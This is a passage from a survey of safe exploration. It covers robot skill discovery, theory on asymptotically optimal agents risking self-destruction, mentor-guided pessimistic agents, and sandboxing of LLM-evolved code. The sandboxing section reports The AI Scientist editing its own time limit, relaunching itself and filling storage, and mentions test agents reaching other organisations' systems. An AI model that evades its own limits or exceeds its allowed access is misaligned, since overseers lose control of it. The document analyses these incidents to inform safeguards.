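The algorithm also used the recovery moves as extra tests. Whenever the robot reused a stored behaviour to return, the algorithm replaced that behaviour's recorded values with a weighted average, 20 per cent old and 80 per cent new. If the archive listed a walk as covering 30 centimetres and it now covered only 20, the new entry would be 22. This partly corrects for lucky first trials without separate tests.

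### What counted as danger

Both studies gave the robot a map of the dangerous area and defined danger by position alone. A robot that strayed into that area could usually walk back. There were other hazards, so Smith and colleagues limited the range of every joint to keep the legs from hitting the body, and restricted the hips further to make the robot less likely to turn upside down. These fixed limits applied to every candidate, so the method didn't rely on predictions to avoid those faults.

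A recovery policy acts only after a violation, so it can't help when the harm is irreversible. In the ground-robot experiments of *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, a state is unsafe if the robot would tip over or get stuck there. The explorer consistently reached its goals without entering such states, while the comparison method often failed. But the explorer was travelling to a given destination, which requires much less variety than filling an archive.

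### Learning many skills on hardware since 2025

The fullest recent attempt on a physical robot is URSA, which Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*. A commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learned a range of ways to walk from five hours of its own experience. URSA also learns by simulating trials in a model, but it trains one neural network that can perform many skills on request. A skill is defined by the average of some features over time, such as the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground. In the main experiment, another network generated the features automatically by summarising joint angles and body height in two numbers.

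URSA treats falling as a danger, which the earlier experiments did not. The designers defined a safe posture as an uprightness score above 0.7. URSA adds skills to its stored collection only from safe states. Its network also learns to keep an expected total at or below zero, where each moment adds 0.7 minus the uprightness score.

Because the limit applies to a total, time spent upright can offset time spent on the ground. If a standing robot scores 1 and a toppled one scores 0, a skill that spends 70 per cent of its time standing and 30 per cent on the ground has an average cost of 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, ignoring the lower weight that URSA gives to later costs. This satisfies the limit, but the skill would still earn little reward because forward movement counts only while the robot is upright. In a second experiment, on matching requested speeds, the researchers used a cost that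 never goes below zero, which prevents this offsetting.

In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. With a damaged leg, the real robot tried up to eight stored skills to find one that still worked, and it beat a single-skill learner in three of five damage scenarios, with only two runs per scenario. A person still had to return the robot whenever it left the training area, and Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often it fell, so the number of unsafe trials in those five hours is unknown. They acknowledge that URSA has no explicit reward for discovering new skills and may miss novel ones. This weaker push towards novelty may partly explain why it avoids unsafe behaviour.

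Recent skill discovery still runs mostly in simulation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that learning a stable gait on a physical two-legged robot would take months of continuous operation, with wear, falls and constant supervision. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) adds a reward for safe, stable movement while a simulated four-legged robot discovers skills, then runs those skills on a real one. Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, had simulated robots learn to climb and to jump off walls before a real robot leapt over a gap. For robot arms, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, had a language model write the success test, performance scores and behaviour descriptors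 for a quality-diversity search that also ran entirely in simulation.

*SLAC* (2025) penalises collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes of action while a simulated robot learns skills, to make those skills safer to use on a real robot. It used the same penalty for all its real-robot tasks, so the designer didn't have to list the dangers of each one. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses people's preferences to steer simulated agents away from hazards. A weight sets how strongly the preferences count, and when the weight was negative, the method found skills that people would reject.

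### Where a recovery policy comes from

Reset-free QD gets its recovery moves from its own archive, but a robot arm about to snap a connector needs more specific ones. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a recovery policy on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered a real arm away from near-failures. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action the learning robot proposes and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, the recovery policy acts instead.

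The robot learned to insert a USB plug in three separate three-hour sessions per method.

| Rule for stepping in | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Predicted risk, with a conventional critic | 35 | 68% |
| Predicted risk, with the new critic | 32 | 66% |
| Predicted risk or high uncertainty, with the new critic | 15 | 83% |

Adding uncertainty to the rule roughly halved the unsafe events and improved the final result. This is good evidence that uncertainty can be used to detect danger on real hardware, but one unsafe event every 12 minutes is still a lot, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee. The robot was also learning a single task, whereas a search for novelty would keep proposing unfamiliar actions, many of which this rule would block. The critic is trained before the online sessions begin, so unless a diverse search retrained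 it on new data, the set of permitted actions would change little.

Recovery policies can also be unreliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained one for each of several simulated robots, over millions of steps and with ordinary resets. The policy for a four-legged robot often failed to stabilise it, probably because the training reward discouraged the forceful movements needed. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent develop recovery skills from failures in a simulated copy of the workstation. Real robot arms then used these skills, and people had to step in less often as training went on.

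Humanoid robots are harder to protect because they fall easily. According to *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), researchers usually hang them from a fixed frame, which limits the movements they can try. The paper describes a system in which another robot protects the humanoid. *STRIDE* (2026) reports that stiffer joint control and the use of the body's symmetry together reduced falls in simulated humanoid training by 81 per cent.

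Claims of autonomy are hard to compare when robots rely on outside support. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot with few manual resets may still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections. It recommends that researchers also record interventions that block an action before it reaches the robot. If a supervisor blocks 50 dangerous trials and one gets through, an accident count includes only that one.

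## Can an agent that must try everything stay safe?

The robots that learned on their own hardware relied on a map of the danger, fixed joint limits or a recovery policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent without such help that must learn to do well in whatever world it is in. The paper proves that, under one assumption about that world, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

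Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Researchers call such a world ergodic. The assumption fails for a robot that can fall down the stairs and break.

### What the agent has to achieve

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. Write V* for the value of the best possible policy and V for the value of the agent's own, both measured from the agent's present position. There are two versions of the requirement:

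- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, V* − V approaches zero with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every computable environment, the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches zero with probability 1.

An environment is computable if a computer program could simulate it, including any chance events.

Suppose one lever pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have pulled it 100 times by step 10,000, or 1 per cent of the time. That share keeps shrinking toward zero, so the agent can be weakly optimal here. It isn't strongly optimal, because it never stops pulling the worse lever.

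An agent can meet both requirements even after an accident. If it is stuck in a trap where every action brings zero reward, no agent could do better from there, so it counts as optimal.

### Why such an agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues assume that the real world contains no heaven, meaning no sequence of actions brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent in heaven could stop exploring because nothing could be better. Under this assumption, an agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for most of the period it cares about.

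They also define an event as remaining accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and some fixed, computable plan of k steps, carried out from that situation, can cause the event. The probability that the plan causes the event must be at least ε every time, where ε is a constant above zero. For example, a robot might pass the top of a staircase every day, and driving at the stairs for five time steps might have a 1 per cent chance of destroying it.

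The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent will drive at the stairs infinitely often:

1. Suppose it does so only seven times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eighth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum forever. This world is computable, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.
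4. In the second world, the best policy at the top of the stairs has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays clearly below 1, because there is no heaven along the path it actually follows. This gap returns each time it passes the stairs, so the agent isn't strongly optimal in the second world, which contradicts the starting point.

The proof extends to a plan of several steps by repeating this argument one step at a time. Every attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk, so the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

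The same reasoning applies to any event, so with probability 1 each event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning the opportunity no longer recurs in a fixed share of all steps.

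The second world in the proof is absurd, and a sensible agent would give it a tiny probability and stay away from the stairs, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to test even unlikely possibilities like this one. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

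AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable world models by their probability and maximises expected reward, doesn't have to try everything. In a simplified example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. At the first step, trying the second button once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. It may therefore miss higher rewards that begin at step 150, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

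### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to do well in every computable environment. SafeOpt's guarantee covers a much narrower class of problems, in which measured safety changes gradually and the search starts from a safe seed, so the two results don't conflict.

The theorem also describes the limit of infinite time, so it gives no bound on when the fatal attempt will happen. That might be after a billion steps, long after the owner has stopped using the robot. The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. If someone puts a gate across the stairs, that route to destruction becomes inaccessible, however often the agent tries to drive at them. A designer would want to make harm to other people inaccessible in the same way.

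Novelty search is outside the theorem because it isn't guaranteed to achieve optimal reward in any environment, let alone all of them. But the survival calculation doesn't depend on why an agent repeats a risk. An open-ended search that kept returning to every kind of behaviour, including one with a fixed chance of disaster, would have the same odds of survival.

An agent can therefore stay safe if its designer relaxes at least one of the theorem's assumptions. The designer can accept less than optimal performance, rule out some environments beforehand, or provide outside help.

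### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor from time to time, more often when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

The experiment placed Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where some squares gave rewards and others were permanent traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The result only illustrates the principle, because it comes from one small grid with a mentor that could avoid every trap.

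Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but nothing protects it when it acts alone. It then does whatever it expects to bring the most reward, and could still enter a trap if it has generalised wrongly from what it saw.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent plan for the worst. It ranks its world models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β of the total, and picks the policy with the best worst-case value among the models it kept. Suppose it has four models and is comparing a familiar plan with a new one:

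| Model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

The new plan is much better on average. If β is 0.8, the agent keeps only models A and B. The worst case is then 0.8 for the new plan and 0.5 for the familiar one, so the agent tries the new plan. If β is 0.95, the agent also keeps C, which lowers the worst case to 0.1 for the new plan and 0.4 for the familiar one, so it stays with the familiar plan.

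The agent decides whether to ask for help by sampling a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case, by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst case of zero. Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

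### Events that have never happened before

The main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet occurred. Let w be the prior probability the agent gives to a world that is exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops forever once E happens. Then:

chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w

Until E happens, the evidence can't distinguish this doomed world from the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomed world among the models it plans for, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. A pessimistic agent thus refuses to act because of a possible catastrophe it has no evidence for, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to act on the possibility of an undiscovered heaven, also without evidence.

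The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, as long as some program could recognise E within set limits on time and memory and the agent's models include all worlds within similar limits. But β may need to be very close to 1. If w is one in 100,000 and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the real world and its doomed twin both gain probability as the evidence rules out other models.

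The mentor supplies the safety knowledge, but only has to avoid causing danger, not recognise it. A person might never carry out a long, dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated to stumble on, even if they wouldn't see the danger in it. A supervisor who has to block bad actions needs to know more, because they must recognise which actions are dangerous.

The theorem doesn't protect against a catastrophe that the mentor causes. It also stops applying to that kind of event, because the event now has a precedent. For example, if the mentor occasionally drives through a red light, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't. Nobody can run the full agent either, because planning with so many world models is computationally intractable except in very simple cases.

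### What lies beyond the mentor's experience

One objection to pessimism is that the agent may never learn anything its mentor doesn't already know. Suppose the mentor always walks around a hill that has a tunnel through it. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the tunnel collapsing on the first visitor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore stays out and never learns whether the tunnel is safe. Cohen and Hutter prove something close to this as a safety result. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that its mentor would never take.

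One reply is that the agent can do better than its mentor. In a simple case, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

They also expect a pessimistic agent to outperform human mentors on harder tasks. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent certain given what those people have observed. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use those patterns. The only stronger performance guarantee known for such general environments is asymptotic optimality, which rules out safety.

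The first two replies show that the agent can make better use of its mentor's experience than the mentor does, but they don't show that it would enter the tunnel. In the coin example, the mentor had already chosen heads many times. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument about human mentors is informal, and they leave the comparison to future experiments. In the third reply, they more or less concede the objection and argue that nobody has a safe alternative.

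The agent can still try some new things. If it has watched its mentor walk through a hundred similar tunnels, it may be confident enough to enter another one. The mentor can also explore, and the agent will learn from the result. But the amount of novelty then depends on how adventurous the mentor is, and a bolder mentor is also more likely to set a dangerous precedent.

### Going only where return is possible

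Other methods let the agent explore for itself but restrict where it can go. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random moment. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent back to its starting point with probability at least δ.

The agent needs a single return policy that accounts for everything it is unsure about. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way back is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A way back exists on both maps, but the agent doesn't know which way to turn. If a wrong turn is fatal, the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of returning safely.

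Safety also depends on the whole policy, not just on single places or actions. If each crossing of a ledge has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the robot, a policy that crosses once can be 99 per cent safe, but one that crosses 100 times is only 37 per cent safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Any policy that meets this condition is safe if the agent's beliefs are right, but some safe policies don't meet it.

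They tested this with a simulated rover on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) in its model of the terrain.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
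|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. The cautious versions that accepted more risk learned much more, although few operators would accept a 30 per cent chance of losing an expensive rover. A version that required a 98 per cent chance of return but calculated it from the average predicted terrain did as badly as the unrestricted one, so the agent has to plan with the full range of its uncertainty.

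The agent can explore any place that has a reliable way back, even if no mentor has been there. It avoids one-way trips, including harmless ones that lead somewhere better. The agent judges safety from its prior beliefs, which here were based on satellite measurements of height. If those beliefs are too confident, a trip that the agent considers 98 per cent safe may be far riskier.

An agent can also do harm and still meet the requirement of being able to return. For example, a rover could crush a scientific instrument and then drive home. Turchetta and colleagues partly address this by also requiring every state on the way back to be safe, but someone still has to define what makes a state safe.

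### Optimism about information, pessimism about harm

Agents can also explore without a guaranteed way home if they limit the harm they expect to do. ActSafe, the method that As and colleagues tested on simulated balancing tasks, chooses each exploration policy by solving this problem:

maximise the total model uncertainty along the path, under the most favourable plausible model

subject to: expected cost ≤ d, under the least favourable plausible model

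Here d is the limit on harm, such as a number of collisions. Suppose d is 4 and there are three plausible models. They predict that policy A will cause 1, 2 or 6 collisions and pass through states with a total uncertainty of 5, 8 or 9. For policy B, they predict 1, 2 or 3 collisions and a total uncertainty of 4, 6 or 7. ActSafe rejects A because it could cause 6 collisions, which is over the limit. It chooses B and values it at 7, the most optimistic estimate of the information B would provide.

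After a fixed number of exploratory episodes, ActSafe starts to pursue the task's reward. Its guarantees of safety and near-optimal performance assume that the model is well calibrated and that the agent begins with at least one safe policy. They could also require an enormous number of exploratory episodes. The formula for that number grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

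Practical versions replace the exact model with a group of neural networks and lose the strict guarantee. In simulated navigation from camera images, ActSafe violated its limits much less than competing methods, but only after 200,000 steps without safety penalties, which were less than 5 per cent of the data. On three tasks where reward was rare, it did far better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and it broke the safety limit once across the three. Searching for information therefore helped with the task as well as with safety.

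*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises ActSafe for ignoring the task while it explores, which can mean poor performance for a long time. The paper's method, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together, with a cautious policy as a fallback. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the forecast is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the action leads somewhere unfamiliar, a penalty for uncertainty might raise the forecast to 7, bringing the total to 11, and the cautious policy takes over.

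SOOPER practises in a learned simulation, where each run ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in. The agent then receives only the reward that policy could be relied on to earn, so it learns to avoid triggering the policy when a better safe alternative exists. It can visit places the cautious policy would avoid, as long as enough budget remains. The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent stays within budget in every episode, and it also proves a limit on the total reward lost during learning. It reports better safety and performance than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, as well as a test on real hardware.

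Both methods learn in episodes and start afresh after each one. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* removes these resets. Its agent only follows plans that would end in a known safe set under every plausible model, and picks one that would pass through an informative state under at least one of them. If the agent misses that state, the difference between its actual path and the predicted one shows how its model was wrong. Either way, it gains information without following an unsafe plan, provided the true dynamics are among those it considers plausible. The paper applies the method to simulated car racing and drone flight. Like SafeOpt, the method can't discover safe options that are cut off from the ones it starts with or has already found.

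These agents have far more room for novelty than a pessimistic agent that relies on a mentor, because they can do things nobody has shown them. But they depend more on their designers, who must supply a safe starting policy or safe set, a measure of harm and a realistic range of models. ActSafe and SOOPER are pessimistic about how the world will respond to an action, but not about what counts as harm. If the designer's cost function includes collisions but omits chemical spills, a spill has zero cost even in the worst case.

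An overconfident model is also dangerous, because every safeguard depends on it. If the real dynamics fall outside SOOPER's range of plausible dynamics, its forecast can be too low, and the cautious policy may take over too late. That policy could also be unsafe if its designers trained it in a simulator and underestimated how much the real world differs from the simulation.

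## How is evolved code kept from doing harm while it is tested?

Testing a computer program can harm the computer that runs it and anything that computer can reach, just as testing a robot can break the robot. In many recent searches over programs, a language model writes the candidates, and each one has to be run to find out how good it is. Engineers run them all in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach or use, and rarely try to certify them one by one.

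### How language models evolve programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success of this approach. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model wrote short functions that ranked the points, another program built a set from each ranking, and an evaluator checked and scored the set. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the maximum size of such sets.

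AlphaEvolve is the successor to FunSearch. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples. Two similar programs are open source: OpenEvolve, which is modelled on AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve, which was developed at Sakana AI (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025).

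According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve calls for every candidate. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) sets out the loop that OpenEvolve then repeats:

1. Pick a parent program from a MAP-Elites archive.
2. Write a prompt that contains the parent and a few other archived programs.
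3. Have the language model propose changes to the parent's code.
4. Apply the changes to produce a candidate.
5. Run the candidate in the evaluator and score it.
6. Offer the candidate to the archive under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

In that study, the behaviour descriptor consisted of the program's length and a measure of how much its code differed from other code. The search compared code using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Both parts come from the program's text, so the search can calculate them without running the program, whereas a maze robot's stopping place is unknown until the robot has run.

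ShinkaEvolve saves evaluations by discarding near copies of existing programs before running them. If a proposed program's embedding similarity to an existing one exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. On a test problem, packing 26 circles into a square, this filter improved results substantially. It also makes the programs that do run less like those already tested. But similarity of text is a poor guide to danger, because changing one folder name can turn a program that deletes its own temporary files into one that deletes the user's documents.

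### Why each test runs unreviewed code

These searches produce programs faster than people can read them. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that build grids of zeros and ones under certain restrictions. They ran 51 searches of at least 300 iterations each. Every iteration produced a new program to run, for a total of at least 15,300. Every 100 iterations took about ten minutes. At one minute per program, a person would need at least 255 hours to read them all.

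Reading evolved code may not reveal what it will do. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode for mathematical problems, each evolved program is a search method. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and it may try millions of constructions in that time.

Automatic checks before a run are mostly meant to catch broken programs. In the study of OpenEvolve's loop, the first check confirmed that a candidate was valid Python with valid imports, and about 100 per cent of the language model's valid output passed. ShinkaEvolve also checks that a proposal has left the fixed parts of the program unchanged, but a program that fills the disk could pass all of these checks.

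The methods that enlarge a known-safe region don't transfer well to programs. They need similar candidates to be similarly safe, but changing one character can make a harmless program harmful. A sandbox applies the same limits to every candidate, so it doesn't depend on predicting which programs are safe. As long as the limits hold, the search can test programs no matter how novel they are.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

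The best-known early accidents involved a system that evolved research projects. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system of the same name, which used language models to propose machine-learning ideas, write and run the experiments, and write papers about the results. Its developers had built in little sandboxing, and they reported several problems:

- In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself. The number of running processes kept growing until a person stepped in.
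- In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.
- It occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

Dharna and colleagues, who include some of the system's developers, add that the system changed the time limit from two hours to four. The developers told them that such attempts were easy to spot and patch at the time, but more capable systems might be harder to oversee. This later account describes the setting as a "controlled sandbox", while the 2024 paper acknowledges "minimal direct sandboxing". Readers can therefore learn little about the protection from the word "sandbox" unless a paper also lists the limits.

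These accidents didn't require any malicious purpose. Saving copies during training is normal practice, and here the code did it too often. The time limit failed because it was in code that the system could edit. A separate program that stops the run from outside would not have this weakness.

The developers recommended running the system in a container, limiting its storage and blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They also reported that loose restrictions had helped when they forgot to create the folder for one set of results, because the system detected and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. A sandbox that blocked all file changes would have prevented this repair, but one that gave the system a temporary folder to change freely could have allowed it while protecting everything else.

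### The ordinary safeguards

Most of the accidents that can happen outside the score have a standard remedy:

| What can go wrong | Ordinary safeguard |
|---|---|
| A program never finishes | A time limit that a separate process enforces |
| A program starts more and more processes | A limit on the number of processes |
| A program uses up memory or disk space | Limits on both |
| A program changes or deletes files | Read-only access, plus a temporary folder for output |
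| A program contacts outside systems or downloads something | No network access, or a short list of permitted addresses |
| A program reads or reveals passwords and access keys | No secrets stored where the program runs |
| A program leaves something behind that affects the next test | A fresh environment for every candidate |

The simplest way to enforce these safeguards is to run each candidate as a separate process, which the evaluator can stop if it takes too long. But a process normally has the same access to files and the network as the user who started it. A container gives the program its own view of files, network and other processes, but shares the core of the operating system with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is more fully separated from the host, but it usually takes longer to start and uses more memory.

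*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes further safeguards. Some tools intercept a program's requests to the operating system and apply a safety policy to each one. Coding agents typically restrict access to files, network connections and the environment variables where users often keep access keys. They also keep detailed logs, which help engineers find out which candidate caused an accident.

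Published limits on generated code vary with the task. *EVE* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, allows the code five seconds and 2,000 characters, and bars it from using the network or starting other programs. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), which tackles optimisation problems, allows 60 seconds and 1,024 megabytes of memory. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) mentions a 1,000-second limit in work with AlphaEvolve.

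A longer time limit gives slow but promising programs time to finish, but it also wastes more time on programs that never will. If 1,000 candidates got stuck in endless loops, one machine would lose about an hour and 20 minutes with a five-second limit, nearly 17 hours with a 60-second limit and more than 11 days with a 1,000-second limit. However, a short limit may remove useful stepping stones.

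### What the main systems document

Papers on program evolution describe the search in much more detail than how the evolved code is isolated. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) includes a comparison that lists a distributed sandbox, spread over many machines, for the two Google DeepMind systems. The FunSearch code that Google DeepMind published does not include the sandbox, so anyone running it on untrusted programs has to provide one.

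AlphaEvolve is now also available as a commercial service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service generates the code and sends tasks to evaluators. In a Google tutorial, the evaluator is the user's own computer, and the cloud service only generates candidates. Whoever sets up the evaluator is therefore responsible for isolating it.

OpenEvolve also leaves much of the decision to the user. It writes each program to a temporary file for evaluation. Its installation notes, reproduced by the software-security company Socket, list Docker (a common tool for running containers) as optional. The example in those notes runs the whole search in one container and shares the user's current folder with it. This separates the search from most of the computer, but not from that folder. The part of the search that calls the language model usually needs network access and an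 access key, so a more cautious user would run the evaluator in a separate container without either.

The main text of the ShinkaEvolve paper explains how the system runs and scores programs but doesn't describe a sandbox. Bhan and colleagues don't describe one for their OpenEvolve searches either. Sander's system, Discovery Loop, ran for about eight hours overnight on a home computer, with six evaluations at a time and a limit of 120 seconds each. Sander describes a separate program that checks the solutions but doesn't mention isolating the programs that produce them.

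A missing description of isolation doesn't prove there was none, and neither Sander nor Bhan and colleagues report an accident. But the lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that isolation is unnecessary, because programs that arrange circles or fill grids are unlikely to use the network or touch other files. A search over programs that manage files or servers would be a harder test.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports running each program in a new temporary folder every time and returning only the text it prints. It also instructs the language model not to touch files outside that folder. The new folder keeps leftovers from one run out of the next, but the instruction works only if the model follows it. Blocking access to other files would protect them even if the model made a mistake.

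### When the language model can act for itself

In OpenEvolve, the language model only returns text, and its code doesn't run until the evaluator starts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that instead uses coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and correct errors by themselves. Each agent may work on one candidate for up to an hour. On the circle-packing problem, Vesper reached higher scores than OpenEvolve with the same budget of language-model text, even though it produced far fewer programs.

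The agents run code while they are still writing a candidate, so a sandbox around the final evaluation doesn't contain these earlier runs. Vesper's agents have unrestricted access to files within their workspace. To keep them from overwriting one another's work, Ishibashi and colleagues used Git worktrees to give each agent its own working copy of the project. This let four agents work at once, which cut the longest experiment from an estimated 70 hours to 20.

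Giving each agent its own worktree prevents conflicts as long as the agents stay in their own copies. Ishibashi and colleagues call this complete isolation of the file system, but a worktree is only a separate folder and doesn't restrict access to the rest of the computer. Restricting that access also requires a container or virtual machine around each agent.

The risk extends beyond a user's own files. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents being tested had reached other organisations' computer systems.

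### Access and speed

The strictest sandbox has no network, no secrets and no special hardware, but many research tasks need at least one of these. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) evolves encryption code for TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning. The evaluator needs access to a TPU to measure how fast the code runs on a real chip. In one ShinkaEvolve experiment, evaluating a candidate meant training a language model with 556 million parameters on more than two billion tokens (pieces of text), which required powerful processors, a large dataset and the usual machine-learning packages.

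Another ShinkaEvolve experiment evolved programs that solve competition mathematics problems by querying a language model. Each program could send up to ten queries per problem and was tested three times on 30 problems, for a maximum of 900 queries. If the model runs on another company's servers, these programs need a connection to those servers to work.

Designers can often supply what a task needs without giving the code full access. They can install packages beforehand and provide a read-only copy of the data. If the code needs to query a language model, a trusted program outside the sandbox can hold the access key, forward only permitted queries and stop after a set number, such as 900. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration*, a guide to testing AI agents, describes running each problem in a container with its own files, network and processes, and notes that agents inside still need to reach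 the server that runs their model. Each exception to the isolation takes work to set up and leaves another connection that the designer has to secure.

Isolation also takes time. Google Cloud reports a demonstration in which its service started, ran and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average delay of half a second, though this is the vendor's own figure for a short program. Bhan and colleagues' searches tested a program about every six seconds, so an extra half-second per test would have slowed them by about 8 per cent if the tests ran one after another. The same delay would add 0.5 per cent to a test that takes 100 seconds, but would make one that takes a hundredth of a second 51 times as long.

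The total time added by isolation also depends on how many programs the search tests. ShinkaEvolve found a record circle packing with about 150 evaluations, so half a second of overhead per evaluation would add 75 seconds. For a million evaluations, it would add nearly six days on one machine. More efficient searches can therefore use stronger isolation, even if it is slower, and they also run fewer risky programs.

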